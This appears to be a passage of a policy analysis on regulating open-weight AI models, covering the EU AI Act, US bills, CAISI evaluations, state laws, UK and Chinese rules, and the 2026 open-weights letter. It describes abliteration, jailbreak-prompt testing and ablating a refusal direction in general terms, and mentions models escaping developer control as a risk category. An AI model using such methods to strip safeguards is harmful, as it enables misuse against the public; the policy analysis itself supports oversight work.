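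The threshold sensibly spares the thousands of people who fine-tune open models for harmless reasons from a provider's duties, which they could not realistically carry out. But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of the effect on its safety. A large training run in a new language may barely change a model's refusals, while a small edit can remove most of them.

The original developer still has some responsibility. If its model poses systemic risk, the developer should have considered before release that people would remove the guardrails. But the Act doesn't require it to supervise every later copy, which it would have no practical way to do. The Irish Times makes a similar point about regulating models where they are developed, since people can copy and alter them outside the developer's control.

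A company that builds an altered model into a product has separate duties for that product, but they are demanding mainly for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it never refuses. A rule for businesses that sell access to models with refusal removed would fill part of this gap and be easier to enforce than one aimed at anonymous uploaders.

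### American federal policy

Federal policy has favoured open weights under both recent administrations. In 2024 the NTIA advised the government to monitor open models for risks but not to restrict them yet, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release them.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for the most advanced models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

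In late April, House lawmakers saw a demonstration of abliterated models that prompted Representative Ogles's remark about a black market. WXXI News says the counterterrorism consortium NCITE hosted the event. The proposals that followed mostly concern a model's capabilities or country of origin.

Several proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Such powers would work on a hosted service at any time. With open weights, they are useful mainly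 before publication, because an order to the developer does not affect copies on other people's computers.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, focuses on models before their release. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models and to information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

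The bill would also require a review after a "substantial modification", before the model is deployed. Abliteration might count if regulators defined that term by a change's effect on safety, but it might not if they defined it by the change's size. Even if it did count, the agency could not review thousands of uploads.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge for the order. The framework behind the draft would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI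 revenue exceeds $500 million or whose spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. It would probably not cover a startup that removes refusal from someone else's model and sells access.

OpenAI also wants binding rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked for independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment, with duties that depend on a model's capabilities.

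Other proposals concern Chinese models. Gottheimer's CHINA FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. In November, a congressional report urged the US to reduce its reliance on Chinese models, partly by building up its own. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, praises that idea but finds the report vague about the security risks.

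Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Republicans hope to pass one by Representative Jay Obernolte before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing AI testing body, into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it is not yet clear what they will do about AI.

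### What government evaluators test

CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. Its tests provide useful information about capabilities, but much less about what happens after someone removes a model's refusal behavior.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It gave the model 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, first alone and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreak prompts. GLM-5.2 refused most requests in both cases. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Text attacks caused a similar loss of ability in some tests of Claude.

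GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. With so few tasks, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 26 per cent, but the result still suggests that its refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the danger of the task.

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound, because they measure misuse through prompts alone and open-weight models are also vulnerable to abliteration. It did not test any model with its trained refusals removed. In the capability tests, it switched off the external safeguards on closed American models but left their refusal training in place. If a model held back on some tasks, its score would understate its capability.

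CAISI already had GLM-5.2's weights, so it could have closed this gap with fairly little effort by ablating the refusal direction and repeating both the capability tests and the 30 requests. Doing the same for Claude or GPT would require the developer's help, and for a text-only service the result would mainly show what someone who stole the weights could do.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters that customers encounter, but ran GLM-5.2 without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. This is realistic for attackers, who can run open weights wherever they like, but it means the safeguard comparison between countries doesn't establish which company trained its model to refuse more reliably. Politicians may still use such results to make broader claims. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary said in a statement published by NIST that the report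 showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

Evaluators can also test a model before its weights are public. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. It did not reach the most serious level of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

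One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and the simulated network had no active defenders. Even so, governments knew roughly what the model could do before anyone could download it. Neither institute had the power to stop the release, and because they tested the hosted version, they could not examine an altered copy.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report on each new model when they deploy it.

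The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers an open release. But it leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. A company could comply without testing the model with its refusals removed, as long as it described its methods honestly.

Its rules on incidents suit closed models better than open ones. Developers must report unauthorized modification or theft of weights if it leads to death or injury, but abliteration is probably authorized when a licence lets anyone modify the model. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but the developer of an open model may never learn that someone used an altered copy.

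An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to explain how their tests dealt with modifications made after training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that required large developers to test whether someone could modify a model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that weakened it and brought it close to California's disclosure law.

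Illinois has regulated some uses of AI directly, for example through a 2025 law that restricts AI therapy. Such a law applies to whoever offers the service, regardless of whether the model is open or has been altered. This avoids having to trace modifications, but it can't prevent private misuse.

### The UK and China

The UK has no general law requiring developers to test advanced models before release. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, or on its own initiative, as with Kimi K3. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, would create a criminal offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offence is aimed at tools made for that purpose, so it would not normally cover a language model with its refusals removed.

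China's main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. Under a 2024 technical standard, these companies should check that a model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones. The second limit discourages companies from passing the test with a model that refuses everything.

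This tests the unaltered model, so it would reveal little about an open release whose refusals can be removed with one edit. A company that hosted an altered version for the Chinese public would be responsible for that service, but the standard doesn't control what people elsewhere do with downloaded weights.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3 intensified the dispute over open weights. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of improperly using American models to build it. The alleged method was distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and reports suggested that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models.

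On 24 July 2026, 25 organizations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against restrictions. Nvidia's version lists Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face among the first signatories. PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later, and Microsoft's version listed more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their best argument against a ban is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while a large community can examine an open model and improve its safeguards.

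Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion supports the point about defenders. Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Security researchers had already complained that Claude's safeguards blocked defensive work. But a closed provider could handle some of these cases by loosening restrictions for verified defenders. The incident is a good reason to preserve access to capable open models, but a weaker one to publish every model regardless of what it can do.

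The claim about scrutiny is partly right. Researchers found the refusal direction by studying open models, and others have since used it to train defences. But scrutiny of open models helps future releases more than existing ones, because the flawed version of an open model stays in circulation, while a developer can fix a closed service for every customer at once.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

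Amodei disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. This objection is weaker for software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. The objection also depends on whether a particular model gives meaningful help, so he wants to settle that question with tests.

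Both sides have commercial interests. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and that Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks accused it of lobbying against cheaper competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large companies. It recommends regulating capability and risk rather than openness alone, with enforceable controls.

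Smaller companies have more to lose from a broad ban. In *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents startups, called such a ban an existential threat to hundreds of companies. Uren reports that in August, 60 per cent of American requests on the routing service OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since the service is designed for switching between models, but the figure also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines.

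Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that nobody could enforce a ban and that governments should prepare for powerful unrestricted models. That is persuasive for models already released, but testing or delaying the next release could give governments more time to prepare. The article also said that Chinese open models could not yet do much damage, which became harder to defend after Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3.

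The developer of the popular abliteration tool told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that a few companies now decide what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models from ordinary people would entrench the powerful. This is a serious objection to rules that let companies choose which lawful subjects a model may discuss. It is a less convincing argument for letting models help with mass-casualty weapons, because having access to the same help doesn't protect people from an attack.

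### What the proposals assume about closed services

Few of these arguments depend on whether steering jailbreaks transfer to closed models. The table separates the proposals that do from those that don't.

| Proposal or argument | Assumption about steering results and closed services |
|---|---|
| Bar companies or agencies from using Chinese open models | Neither |
| Give the government power to block or shut down a model | Neither |
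| Test every highly capable model in the ways people could misuse it | Neither |
| Apply one tampering test, with the same pass mark, to open and closed models | That they apply |
| Expect safeguards developed on open models to protect closed ones | That they apply, at least in part |
| Judge closed services by text attacks alone | That they add nothing useful |

Amodei's proposal belongs in the third row if each test matches the access people will have, and in the fourth if regulators apply one tampering test to everything. The evidence doesn't support using a single test, because seven of the eight unlearned models in Che and colleagues' comparison could have fallen below a common pass mark even though they largely withstood the prompt attacks.

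Relying on text attacks alone is the opposite mistake, though a smaller one. In the same study, tampering results slightly improved predictions of worst-case prompt attacks, and they are much more informative about theft. The expectation in the fifth row is plausible where open and closed models share a weakness, but developers would need to confirm it on their own systems.

Refusal rates would be a poor basis for either kind of rule. CBS News reports that in Tech Against Terrorism's study, unaltered open and closed models scored similarly, while every abliterated model failed. A regulator who looked only at the unaltered models would have missed the main difference between open and closed releases.

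### Rules for published weights and for hosted services

The most useful legal duties for open weights apply before publication, because developers could not comply with a duty to monitor users or recall a dangerous version afterwards. A law could require developers of highly capable models to test altered copies, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testing an ablated copy would add little cost, but testing one that has been trained further would cost far more, which is a good reason to exempt models well below the frontier.

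The developer of a hosted model keeps control of it and can see who is using it, as Hadley notes in an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Regulators can therefore impose continuing duties, such as incident reporting, and order changes after release. They should test the service with all its safeguards on, against people who revise their prompts after each failure, and repeat the tests when the developer adds features such as fine-tuning or steering. The rules should also cover weight security, as the European Code of Practice does until a developer publishes the weights.

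A company that hosts an altered open model should come under the rules for services, because it controls the computers and can check customers' identities, keep records or filter the most dangerous answers. The original developer can't do these things for it. Some customers would move to a provider abroad or run the model themselves, but the largest models need expensive hardware, so the rule would still affect many people who want the most capable versions.

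National rules for releases have a similar limit. An American testing law would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights online. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because it would also be at risk. Without a global agreement, governments can test the hosted version of a model quickly and warn defenders before the weights are released, as they did with Kimi K3.
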